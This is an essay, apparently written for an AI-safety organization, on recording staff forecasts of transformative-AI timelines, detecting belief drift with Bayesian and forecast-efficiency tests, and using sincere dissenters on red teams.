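Lifland's forecasts show why people need to record their reasons at the time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists his median dates for AGI as far back as his records allow. His median moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and then to 2035 in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the first change, though he suspects that AI had progressed faster than he expected. Of the second he writes, "I forget why I updated", adding that it was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Few organizations could reconstruct even this much. Writing down reasons takes time and may favour views that are easy to put into words, so two or three sentences should be enough.

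Once everyone has answered, the coordinator should show all 30 figures, because an average can hide a serious division. If 25 people say 6% and five say 60%, the average is 15%, the same as if everybody had said 15%. The five may know something the others don't, or they may have stopped distinguishing the plan from the forecast. The drawback is that people can see what the majority said before they answer again.

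Discussion lets people share evidence, but it may not produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds, but neither moved substantially towards the other.

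To limit the influence of rank, the coordinator could read out the reasons for the highest and lowest answers before the director speaks. Everyone then gives a second private answer. The assumption register should use the average of the first answers as its credence, so that figures from different years are comparable, and record the second average beside it. If the average rises from 15% to 25% after an hour's discussion, someone should write down which argument caused the rise.

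### Quarterly or yearly rounds

A quarterly round records people's reasons while they still remember them, but managers can learn little about the trend from a single quarter. If nothing relevant happens, the staff's average of 15% should fall to 13.9% after one quarter and to 10.5% after a year. The quarterly fall of 1.1 points is smaller than the average's random error of about 1.3 points, but the yearly fall of 4.5 points is more than three times that error. Rounding to the nearest 5% would also hide the quarterly change, so the coordinator should encourage staff to give precise figures.

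Frequent rounds also take time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which had five or six questions apiece. The invented organization could collect parts A and B every quarter, which should take about ten minutes, and hold the full round with discussion each December, before the assumption lapses. It should fix the dates in advance, because a manager who calls a round whenever a startling new model appears will mostly measure first reactions.

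### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project repeats its forecasts in public, under its members' names. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) tentatively planned to do this every quarter. Although forecasting is their job, the next update slipped to August, partly because the group was finishing another scenario.

In the April update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The update gives a reason for each change. METR had published a new version of its task-length measure, and results for newer models continued the measure's fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months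 to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo, who was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the task length that he thought an automated coder must manage 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one. If the task length that AI can manage doubles every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months. Much of the change in his forecast may therefore reflect a new opinion about what is necessary rather than a new measurement of progress. Readers can see this only because the group listed the two changes separately.

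The longer history is harder to interpret because the event keeps changing. These are some of the entries for Kokotajlo in Lifland and colleagues' list:

| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Parity between human and machine intelligence | About 2070, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 |
| November 2023 | AI can automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
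| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 |

Kokotajlo's views clearly shifted a great deal after 2018, since no plausible difference in definition would explain a gap of forty years. Differences of a few years between rows are weaker evidence of a shift, because they could come entirely from the different events being forecast. A point of no return could come before AI can do all remote work, and automating remote jobs may be easier than matching the best experts.

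Switching from one kind of summary figure to another causes similar trouble. Several newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had moved by comparing his new median with 2027, his most likely year when *AI 2027* came out. His median at the time was 2028.

In August the group changed the question again, making its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, members had not agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. The new condition makes the forecast clearer, but new figures can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose the invented organization's staff think there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out transformative AI by 2029. Their 15% forecast would become about 19% under the new condition (0.15 divided by 0.80), although nobody had changed their mind. They could avoid mistaking this for a real rise by recording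 both figures in the round when the condition changes.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has many more members and a stricter design. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys in 2025: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. The institute surveys the panel roughly monthly, supplies background data and collects written reasons. The latest published round, the tenth, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

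A monthly panel doesn't measure every belief each month, because the subjects change. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated one of its opening questions in the eighth round, about nine months after asking it. Panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

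The eighth round also shows how news can arrive in the middle of a survey. Panellists were forecasting the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the institute gave them a starting figure of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who answered on the last day could have known the forecast was already close to coming true. A small organization can avoid most of this problem by collecting answers within a day or two.

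In the same round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median for AGI leaves out that assumption. If one person held these median views, their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. A later round that dropped the assumption would therefore seem to show a move towards longer timelines, even if no one had changed their mind.

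Changes in who responds can distort comparisons just as badly. In a survey by Murphy and colleagues, 23% fewer experts completed the second round than the first. Respondents also differed from the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 28% of first-round respondents but only 14% of those invited, while employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. When the researchers reweighted the responses to match the invited group, their main results hardly changed. Reweighting corrects for the traits they measured, but people who drop out could also differ in other ways.

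With 30 staff, reweighting would achieve little. The invented organization should publish two averages internally, one for all current staff and one for people who answered both rounds. If the five people at 60% resign and the other 25 stay at 6%, the overall average drops from 15% to 6%, while the average for people who answered both rounds stays at 6%. Because the second average covers only those who stayed, departing staff should fill in the form on their last day so that the director knows which views the organization is losing.

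## Telling unjustified drift from learning

Suppose the invented organization's staff give the 2029 scenario a 15% probability in January 2027 and 30% a year later. They may have come to believe their own plan, or they may have noticed that AI had advanced quickly. Treating every rise as capture will teach people to ignore good evidence, but a manager who accepts any rise that comes with a plausible explanation will never find capture, because there is always enough news about AI to supply one.

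Managers can check for unjustified drift by comparing the new figure with the forecast log, asking whether the staff could have predicted their own revisions, and comparing different groups of people. Each check can mislead, so a warning from any of them is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that the drift is unjustified.

### The credence that the log implies

The log-implied credence is what staff would believe if they updated their last recorded figure only on the events in the log. For example, a log might contain two signposts. Staff wrote beforehand that the first had a probability of 0.8 if the scenario was true and 0.4 if it was false, and it occurred. They gave the second probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and it did not occur. The probability of its not occurring was 0.3 if the scenario was true and 0.6 if it was false.

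| Event | Probability if true | Probability if false | Odds multiplied by | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.15 |
| First signpost occurs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Second signpost does not occur | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The two events cancel out. If the staff's median answer is now 0.30, their odds have risen from 15:85 to 30:70, a factor of about 2.4. To justify the new figure, they must have seen evidence outside the log that is about 2.4 times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. They may well have, since no log contains everything people learn in a year, but somebody should be able to say what that evidence was.

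The log usually leaves out the passage of time, which by itself should have lowered the credence to 10.5%. For the change in credence to be justified, the unlogged evidence would then have to be about 3.6 times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the signposts are independent once you know whether the scenario is true, and they often aren't. If two signposts, each with a factor of 2, both occurred, multiplying would give a credence of 0.41. But if they always occur together, the second adds no evidence and the credence should be 0.26. For signposts that are obviously linked, staff can write down how probable the second is given each outcome of the first.

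The result also depends on probabilities that the staff guessed in January. If they had written 0.8 and 0.3 for the first signpost, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second, the log would imply 0.24, and most of the gap would disappear. A small gap is therefore very weak evidence of unjustified drift.

The calculation is also better done for each person than for the group. Suppose 25 people say 6% and five say 60%, for an average of 15%. If each person correctly doubles their odds, the average rises to 22%, but doubling the odds of the 15% average gives 26%. A manager who used the average would wrongly conclude that the staff had learned too little.

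*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most news about AI timelines is weak evidence, so staff could change their views more than the logged evidence justifies even if they aren't attached to the scenario.

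Looking at the individual steps helps to tell these apart. Staff who went from 0.15 to 0.35 after the first signpost and back to 0.15 after the second overreacted to both. If they went from 0.15 to 0.35 and then only to 0.30, they multiplied their odds by 3 and then by 0.8, while the factors in the log were 2 and 0.5. They gave too much weight to the evidence for the scenario and too little to the evidence against it, as one would expect if they had been captured.

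### Whether the revisions were predictable

If staff could tell in January that their estimate would be 30% a year later, whatever made them confident of that would already be a reason to say 30%. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, the economist William Nordhaus (1987) turned this idea into a test that needs no record of the evidence. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. That information includes the forecaster's own past forecasts, so revisions should not correlate with earlier ones. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that a forecaster who had just revised upwards was likely to do so again.

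The 1985 version of *Forecasting Efficiency* recommends following successive forecasts of one fixed event, which can provide a more powerful test than forecasts of different events. The invented organization has successive forecasts of a fixed event because its question always ends on 31 December 2029.

But a string of rises doesn't show that the latest figure is too high. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, concluded that major forecasters process new information slowly and behave as if they dislike making large, rapid changes. They also found some signs that forecasters move towards a consensus. Someone who absorbs news slowly will raise their estimate in small steps, and their mistake is that the earlier figures were too low, so they should update faster rather than reverse the rises, as captured staff should.

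Revisions are not always predictable, either. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, found that revisions to official estimates of American economic output were large but could not be forecast. A Bank of England paper on British inflation, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, found a bias in expectations, but no significant evidence of inefficient revisions once the tests allowed for the correlations that rational forecasts would produce. Economists with long data series disagree about whether revisions are predictable, so a manager can probably learn little from a correlation based on four quarterly revisions.

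Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed another test from the same idea. A rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure the two quantities as follows, where p is the credence at each date:

movement = sum of (new p − old p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

uncertainty reduction = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

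Suppose the staff's quarterly figures are 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30. Movement is 0.03² + 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0057. Uncertainty rises from 0.1275 to 0.21, so uncertainty reduction is −0.0825, which means the staff have become less certain as they changed their minds.

For a rational forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction must be equal on average. A little algebra shows that for any one revision, the difference between them is:

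movement − uncertainty reduction = (1 − 2 × old p) × (new p − old p)

A rational person's credence next quarter will, on average, equal their credence now. The last bracket therefore averages zero, and so does the difference. But this average is taken over all the ways the year could have gone, and the staff have seen only one of them.

Imagine that each quarter, the staff expected one of two things. Either an event would rule out the scenario completely, such as a verified international ban on training large models until 2030, or no such event would happen and their credence would rise slightly. If they had chosen their figures correctly, there was a 50% chance that they would reach 0.30 by exactly the steps above:

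| Outcome | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, and credence rises to 0.30 | 50% | 0.0057 | −0.0825 |
| A ban in one of the quarters, and credence falls to 0 | 50% | 0.0393 on average | 0.1275 |
| Average of both | | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The averages match, although the figures within each row do not. A perfectly rational staff could therefore have produced a year of steady rises, so the gap between 0.0057 and −0.0825 does not prove that the drift was unjustified.

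*Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the same point about people whose worry about AI has grown slowly for years. Someone might believe that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers first learn how to make it safe. Each year without a solution should worry them slightly more, while a proven solution would sharply reduce their worry at once. Others would be wrong to tell them to extrapolate the trend and adopt now the level of worry it is heading towards.

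Credence in a claim with a fixed end date normally follows the opposite pattern, falling in quiet quarters. A commenter on the post recalled prediction markets on whether leaders such as Vladimir Putin would be assassinated by a certain date, where the price fell steadily. So if the staff's credence in AI by 2029 rose every quarter, it matters whether they can name the bad news they had expected that never came. If nobody expected a ban or anything like it, the example above does not justify the rise.

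In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), which he wrote partly while working for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to become surer when they open the newspaper. But they shouldn't expect their confidence to change on average, because the likely small rise is balanced by an unlikely large fall.

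Nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If the staff at 15% had thought they would probably reach 30%, their expected future credence would already have been above 15%. A rise from 15% to 30% could have had up to a 50% chance, so it is unremarkable by itself. A rise from 15% to 47% should have had at most a 32% chance, and a rise from 1% to 20% at most a 5% chance.

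Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, with an example of a rise in estimated risk that is both predictable and rational. People in a boat are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. A mile on, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, in which case their estimate will rise to 10%. They can therefore expect to get more worried about something that probably won't happen, but only by two points. If they see no sign and jump to 50%, their earlier figures don't support the increase.

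Managers can apply the same reasoning to any piece of evidence by asking staff how likely they thought it was in January. If staff were already 90% sure that a company would release a much better model, the release can raise their credence in the scenario from 15% to at most 16.7% (0.15 divided by 0.90). Even an impressive demonstration is weak evidence for the scenario if everybody expected it.

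Carlsmith had made a mistake of this kind himself. He once estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the advanced systems that might cause one would be developed. Together the figures implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realized he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low. He was right to revise the figure because he had found an inconsistency in it, though to an outsider the change would have looked like unexplained drift, since no event had prompted it.

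Augenblick and Rabin's test needs many series to be informative, and their rule of thumb is to use it only when total movement is at least 3. If each of the 30 staff moved by 0.0057 a year, reaching that total would take more than 17 years, and far longer in practice because they share most of their evidence. Careless answers would also spoil the result, because a random error of 5 percentage points in each answer adds about 0.005 per quarter to the gap between movement and uncertainty reduction. That is over three times a staff member's actual movement in a typical quarter.

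The test works better on the forecast log. If staff update their forecast on a question until it resolves, the expected movement is p × (1 − p), where p is their first forecast. This is 0.21 for questions that start at 30%, so 15 resolved questions are about enough. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 world events and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, so overreacting seems to be a lasting trait. A manager could use the log to learn which colleagues habitually overreact, and take that into account when reading their answers about 2029.

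The test is still a poor detector of capture, because it measures how strongly beliefs return towards 50%, not how strongly they lean towards one answer. Augenblick and Rabin say it is better to detect a steady pull in one direction by checking whether the average change differs from zero. Even that requires a lot of data. They simulated people who updated correctly but started with a belief ten points too high. Checking the average change detected the error in 52% of samples with 100 series, but in only 11% of samples with ten.

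### Comparing groups

If working on a scenario makes people believe in it, then long-serving staff should be more confident in it than newcomers. Suppose 20 long-serving staff give the scenario an average probability of 33%, and ten recent hires give it 24%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the nine-point difference has a standard error of almost six, so chance could explain it.

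Selection could also explain it, if doubters have left. Recruitment can also hide capture, because newcomers who arrive at 33% will look identical to longer-serving staff who have drifted up from 15% to 33%.

Comparing each person with their earlier self gets around much of this. New staff can answer the 2029 question on their first day, before anyone has briefed them on the plan. The organization also needs to know how far the same people would have moved if they had worked somewhere else, and the nearest substitute is people who received a job offer and turned it down. They had enough interest to apply and met the same hiring standard. The comparison might look like this:

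| Group | January 2027 | January 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 staff who answered both times | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| 12 people who declined a job | 17% | 26% | +9 points |

Both groups saw the same public news, so about nine points of the staff's rise look like a response to it, and six remain unexplained. The six points are only suggestive because the groups are small. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points.

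People who turned down the job may also have been less convinced by the scenario at the start, or less willing to follow AI closely afterwards. The staff could also know more than the outsiders. If the staff's scores in the forecast log show that they have predicted nearby events better, their larger rise in confidence in the scenario deserves more trust.

Comparing private and signed answers tests only whether staff report what they believe. If they average 30% when the director can see their names and 20% when nobody can, some of them are telling the director what they think the director wants to hear, and the organization should use the private figure for planning. Matching answers don't rule out capture, because captured staff believe what they say and will give the same figure in private. One fully anonymous round a year would be enough for this comparison, provided that nearly everyone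 takes part, since those who skip it may hold the most unpopular views.

Insiders and outsiders can also agree for bad reasons. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post, suggests that people in the field may treat one another's views as independent when everything they know about timelines comes from the same ten or so people. They would then be overconfident, and groups who talk mostly to each other would converge without good reason. If an outside panel were drawn from the same conferences and mailing lists as the staff, its estimates would rise along with theirs, and a manager would wrongly attribute the rise to the news. The form's question about whose estimates each person relied on is therefore as important for outsiders as for staff.

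### Why AI timelines have shortened since 2020

Many people in AI safety expect transformative AI much sooner than they did in 2020. Some see this as a reasonable response to events, and others suspect that the community has talked itself into it.

There were events to respond to. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* had moved their median date from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, and gave the main reasons. They had once given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving as they grew larger, but OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 were evidence against that. Then Google's Minerva showed that language models could do mathematics, which the commenter had regarded as a last "trip wire". This trip wire was much like a signpost, and it seems to have prompted the commenter to update.

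Readers can check whether these reasons account for the size of the commenter's shift. Ruling out a possibility that had a 30% chance can raise the probability of early AI by a factor of 1.43 at most (1 divided by 0.70). If the commenter had given AI by 2035 a 25% chance, this alone could have raised it to 36%, well short of the 50% that a median of 2035 requires. Minerva and the first item on the commenter's list would have to account for much of the rest. That first item was a decision to stop relying on AI researchers' statements and on Metaculus and to form their own view, which is a change of method rather than new evidence about AI. It also shows that deferring to others can keep a person's timelines long as well as make them short.

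Some of the best evidence for learning comes from forecasters outside AI safety. Both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI tests, and respondents to AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers gave earlier dates after ChatGPT than before it. Most of those respondents don't work for organizations that plan around short timelines, so scenario capture is unlikely to explain the shift.

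Timelines have also moved in both directions. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a podcast episode by Robert Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes how expected dates for AGI moved closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering. Later that year the dates moved away again, and Wiblin gives technical reasons. Training on mathematics and coding had not made the models good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and there weren't enough computer chips to keep extending that time at the same rate. People captured by a short-timeline scenario could easily have dismissed these reasons, but many did not.

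However, Wiblin says he isn't very confident in this explanation, and he contrasts "noisy swings in sentiment" with the gradual improvement of AI itself. By the time he published the episode, opinion was already turning back. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes the programmer Andrej Karpathy calling AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and then reversing his view within two months. There were real improvements in between, but a field that reverses itself every six months on a question about the next decade is probably overreacting to some of the news. Overreaction is a different fault from capture, and it could make predicted dates too late as easily as too early.

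There is also some direct evidence of drift. Lifland admitted that the people around him had partly shaped one of his revisions. Carlsmith noticed his gut reacting to new models even though his explicit beliefs had led him to expect them. A second commenter on the LessWrong post describes how hearing of one convert after another can push a person too far if the converts all relied on the same original evidence. The right response is then to undo some of the change, since extrapolating the trend would make the error worse.

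Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle the dispute, because most of the public record consists of median dates. They prove that one can't rule out any sequence of expected values as irrational without knowing the range of possible values. Median dates also move without any news. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year will always have a median between six and seven years away, so their date recedes by a year every year. Between the start of 2025 and the time of Wiblin's first episode, the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033. If the yearly chance were constant, as in this simple example, about a year of that delay would have happened even if nobody had learned anything.

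By the same reasoning, a forecast date that stays the same for five years hides a real increase in confidence, and timelines have shortened more since 2020 than it seems. Some of that shortening was clearly warranted, since people who expected slow progress made worse predictions about the following years. But people depend most on one another's judgement when they turn test results into a date for transformative AI. Few people recorded in 2020 how likely they thought fast progress would be if transformative AI was near, and how likely if it was far away. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the typical revision was too large. An organization that starts recording them now will at least be able to judge its own later revisions.

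### What to do when a test raises an alarm

The organization should write its rules for an alarm before it knows which way the figures will move. A director who likes the short-timeline programme will otherwise find reasons to accept a rise, and a director who dislikes it will find reasons to doubt one. The invented organization might adopt these rules each January:

1. An alarm occurs when the odds in the staff's answers are more than twice, or less than half, the odds that the log implies, in two rounds running.
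2. Within two weeks, everyone whose credence has changed by more than five points explains the change in writing.
3. Two outside reviewers then assess the explanations within a month.
4. Until they report, nobody moves to or from the short-timeline programme.
5. Afterwards, the director divides the staff using the log-implied credence, adjusted for whatever evidence the reviewers accept.

The threshold is two because the inputs are rough. Plausible changes to the two signposts' probabilities moved the implied odds by a factor of about 1.8, so a lower threshold would flag shifts that came only from guesswork. Waiting for a second round filters out first reactions to a startling model. The rule covers falls as well as rises because a rule that checked only rises would push the organization's credence down over the years, whatever the evidence.

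Each written explanation should include the evidence, the date it appeared, and estimates of how probable it was if the scenario was true and if it was false. People should write separately, since they can pick up a reason from one fluent colleague and later remember it as their own. They should also say how likely they had thought the event was beforehand. "Our January figure was a mistake" is an acceptable explanation if the writer can say what the mistake was, as Carlsmith could. Carlsmith warns against staying consistent with an old view at the expense of being reasonable now. But if staff explain three alarms in a row by saying the starting figure was too low, the reviewers should treat the pattern as drift.

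The reviewers should estimate the scenario's probability from the evidence, without seeing the staff's estimates. They should also look for evidence against the scenario, because staff defending a higher probability have little reason to mention it. At least one reviewer should rely on different sources from the staff, and ideally expect AI much later than the staff do. The reviewers should check whether several pieces of evidence have the same origin. If five colleagues cite five different articles that all rely on one measurement by METR, that measurement should count once.

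Suppose that after a year the log implies a credence of 10.5%, which would justify 11 people on the 2029 scenario, while the staff's 30% would justify about 20. The reviewers accept one new piece of evidence and judge it twice as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. This raises the credence used for planning to 19%, so 16 people work on the scenario in the coming year. Staff who still believe 30% can say so, and the register should record their figure next to the organization's. They may be right, and if staff felt pressure to report 19%, the next round would not measure what they believe.

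If transformative AI really is two years away, a six-week delay takes up about 6% of the remaining time. The rules limit this loss by letting logged evidence count without delay. When a signpost occurs that the staff had judged five times as likely under the scenario, the implied credence rises immediately and no alarm follows. None of the research on forecast revisions tested a procedure like this one, so the organization should also count how many alarms end with the reviewers accepting the staff's explanation in full. If most do, the log is missing the evidence that people actually use, and the staff need better signposts more than further reviews.

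## Setting up a red team for a neglected scenario

When the staff's credence in a scenario rises, outside reviewers can weigh only the arguments that somebody has made. At the invented organization, 14 people have a professional reason to think about 2029, but hardly anyone has a reason to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives in 2045. A red team can do that work. Building a rival plan is more useful here than attacking the main one, as many red teams do, because managers who hear only that their plan is flawed have nothing to switch to.

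### Choosing the scenario

Staff can find a neglected scenario by comparing each scenario's decision weight with the effort it gets. The organization's basic calculation treats everything after 2029 as one scenario, with a credence of 0.85 and a leverage of 1. Splitting that scenario in two might give these figures for January 2027:

| Transformative AI arrives | Credence | Leverage | Decision weight | Staff it merits | Staff it has |
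|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 0.15 | 5 | 47% | 14 | 14 |
| From 2030 to 2039 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 33% | 10 | 14 |
| In 2040 or later, or never | 0.50 | 0.65 | 20% | 6 | 2 |

The late scenario merits six people and has two, so the red team should develop that one.

Captured staff would get a different answer. Suppose their credence in the 2029 scenario has drifted up to 0.47 and the other two credences have shrunk in proportion. The late scenario's decision weight then drops to 7%, or about two people, which is how many already work on it. The more captured the staff are, the less neglected the alternatives will look to them. Managers should therefore repeat the calculation with other people's credences, such as an outside panel's or those of people who turned down a job, and with the staff's own earliest recorded answers.

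The leverage figure is also doubtful. Staff may think they could do little good in the late scenario because nobody has looked for good projects there. If the red team found work that doubled the leverage to 1.3, the scenario would merit ten people instead of six.

### Writing the brief

The brief should tell the team to assume that the scenario is true, and not to argue that it is probable. A team that sets out to prove AI will come late will tend to collect evidence for one side, and colleagues will discount it. But a good plan for a late arrival is useful even to someone who gives that scenario a credence of only 0.2. The invented organization's brief might look like this:

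| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Transformative AI does not arrive before 2040. |
| Plan | Set out what all 30 staff should do in 2028 and 2029 if the assumption is true, including costs and hiring. |
| Signposts | Name three to five events that could happen by the end of 2028. Give the probability of each if AI arrives by 2029, in the 2030s, or later. |
| Projects that would lose value | For each current project, estimate how much of its value would survive if the assumption is true. |
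| Decision at stake | Whether to restart the four-year training fellowship in the 2028 budget. |
| Members | Two staff and one outsider, working half time for eight weeks from 1 September 2027. |
| Reports to | The board and the director, who receive the report on the same day, 27 October. |
| Answer | From the director, in writing, by 24 November. |

This costs 12 weeks of one person's work, or less than 1% of what 30 people do in a year.

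The list of projects will probably cause the most friction, because it names colleagues' work. Suppose six of the 14 people on the 2029 scenario are briefing officials who will soon leave office, four are testing current AI models, and four are improving computer security at AI companies. The team might judge that a late arrival would leave the briefings with a tenth of their value, the testing with half, and the security work with four-fifths. The 14 people would then be doing about as much good as six. Ryan Greenblatt expects work designed for short timelines to carry over fairly well, and the list lets an organization check whether its own projects would. A key assumptions check on the current plan is a quick way to start the list.

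### Believers and devil's advocates

The team could consist of people who expect AI to come late, or people who agree to argue as if they did. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has studied the difference and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose one of eight levels of compensation, from "$1 to $75,000" up to more than $525,000. Nemeth had picked a case in which everyone would favour a low award, and nobody started above $150,000. The messages participants received from their group were prewritten. Some participants found that everyone agreed with them. Others faced one person who argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that person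 to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that people in the devil's advocate group were convincing themselves they had been right.

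Knowing that a devil's advocate is sincere may not make the advocate more effective. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by telling participants that the advocate's own opinion was the same as the case argued, telling them it was the opposite, or leaving it unknown. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with scripted arguments, and then participants suggested as many solutions as they could. People who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, even when participants knew the advocate believed the case.

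In this experiment, an official request to argue was enough to remove the benefit of a believer's dissent, so recruiting believers to a red team may not be enough. A manager who appoints the office sceptic could make the sceptic's views easier to dismiss. It may help to ask for volunteers, have them state their own credence at the top of the report, and let them say where they disagree with the brief. Nobody has tested these remedies.

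Experiments with real disagreement inside groups support the same conclusion. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the groups' bias towards information that supported their favourite option more than a devil's advocate did, and the groups' confidence helped to explain the effect.

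Unlike these three experiments, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured whether people reached the right decision. In the study, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started divided succeeded significantly more often, even when every member's favourite was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. It made no difference whether one member disagreed or all three did, which is encouraging for a small organization that may have only one or two sincere doubters.

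Garold Stasser and William Titus did not find this benefit in a similar experiment in 1985, where 12% of divided groups chose the best option, compared with 24% of united groups. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues designed their study as a sounder test of the same idea, so it probably deserves more weight.

The best-known evidence for devil's advocates is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, which found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues accept that such techniques improve group decisions, but note that the benefit may come from the structure they bring to a discussion rather than from the disagreement. Stephen Coulthart's review in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* also supports devil's advocacy, and finds more generally that conflict tends to improve analysis. But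 Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their preferred view.

The conflict may come partly from what the researchers measured. Schwenk's studies concerned the quality of decisions, while Nemeth counted and rated thoughts and solutions. Someone can privately defend an opinion more strongly after hearing a devil's advocate and still choose a better plan because the advocate mentioned a drawback they had missed. Having more creative solutions to choose from doesn't guarantee a better decision. A sincere dissenter generally seems better than an appointed one, and *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* sums up the research the same way. An appointed critic who does careful work is probably still better than none.

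The invented organization can use its private survey to find believers. The coordinator who keeps the names can privately invite those with the lowest credence in the 2029 scenario, so nobody has to reveal an unpopular view to the director before volunteering. If nobody qualifies, the organization could copy an investment firm that Nemeth describes to Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm requires someone to spend several days writing a case against the decision and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to having a real dissenter, but she offers no evidence that it has improved the firm's returns.

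### Insiders and outsiders

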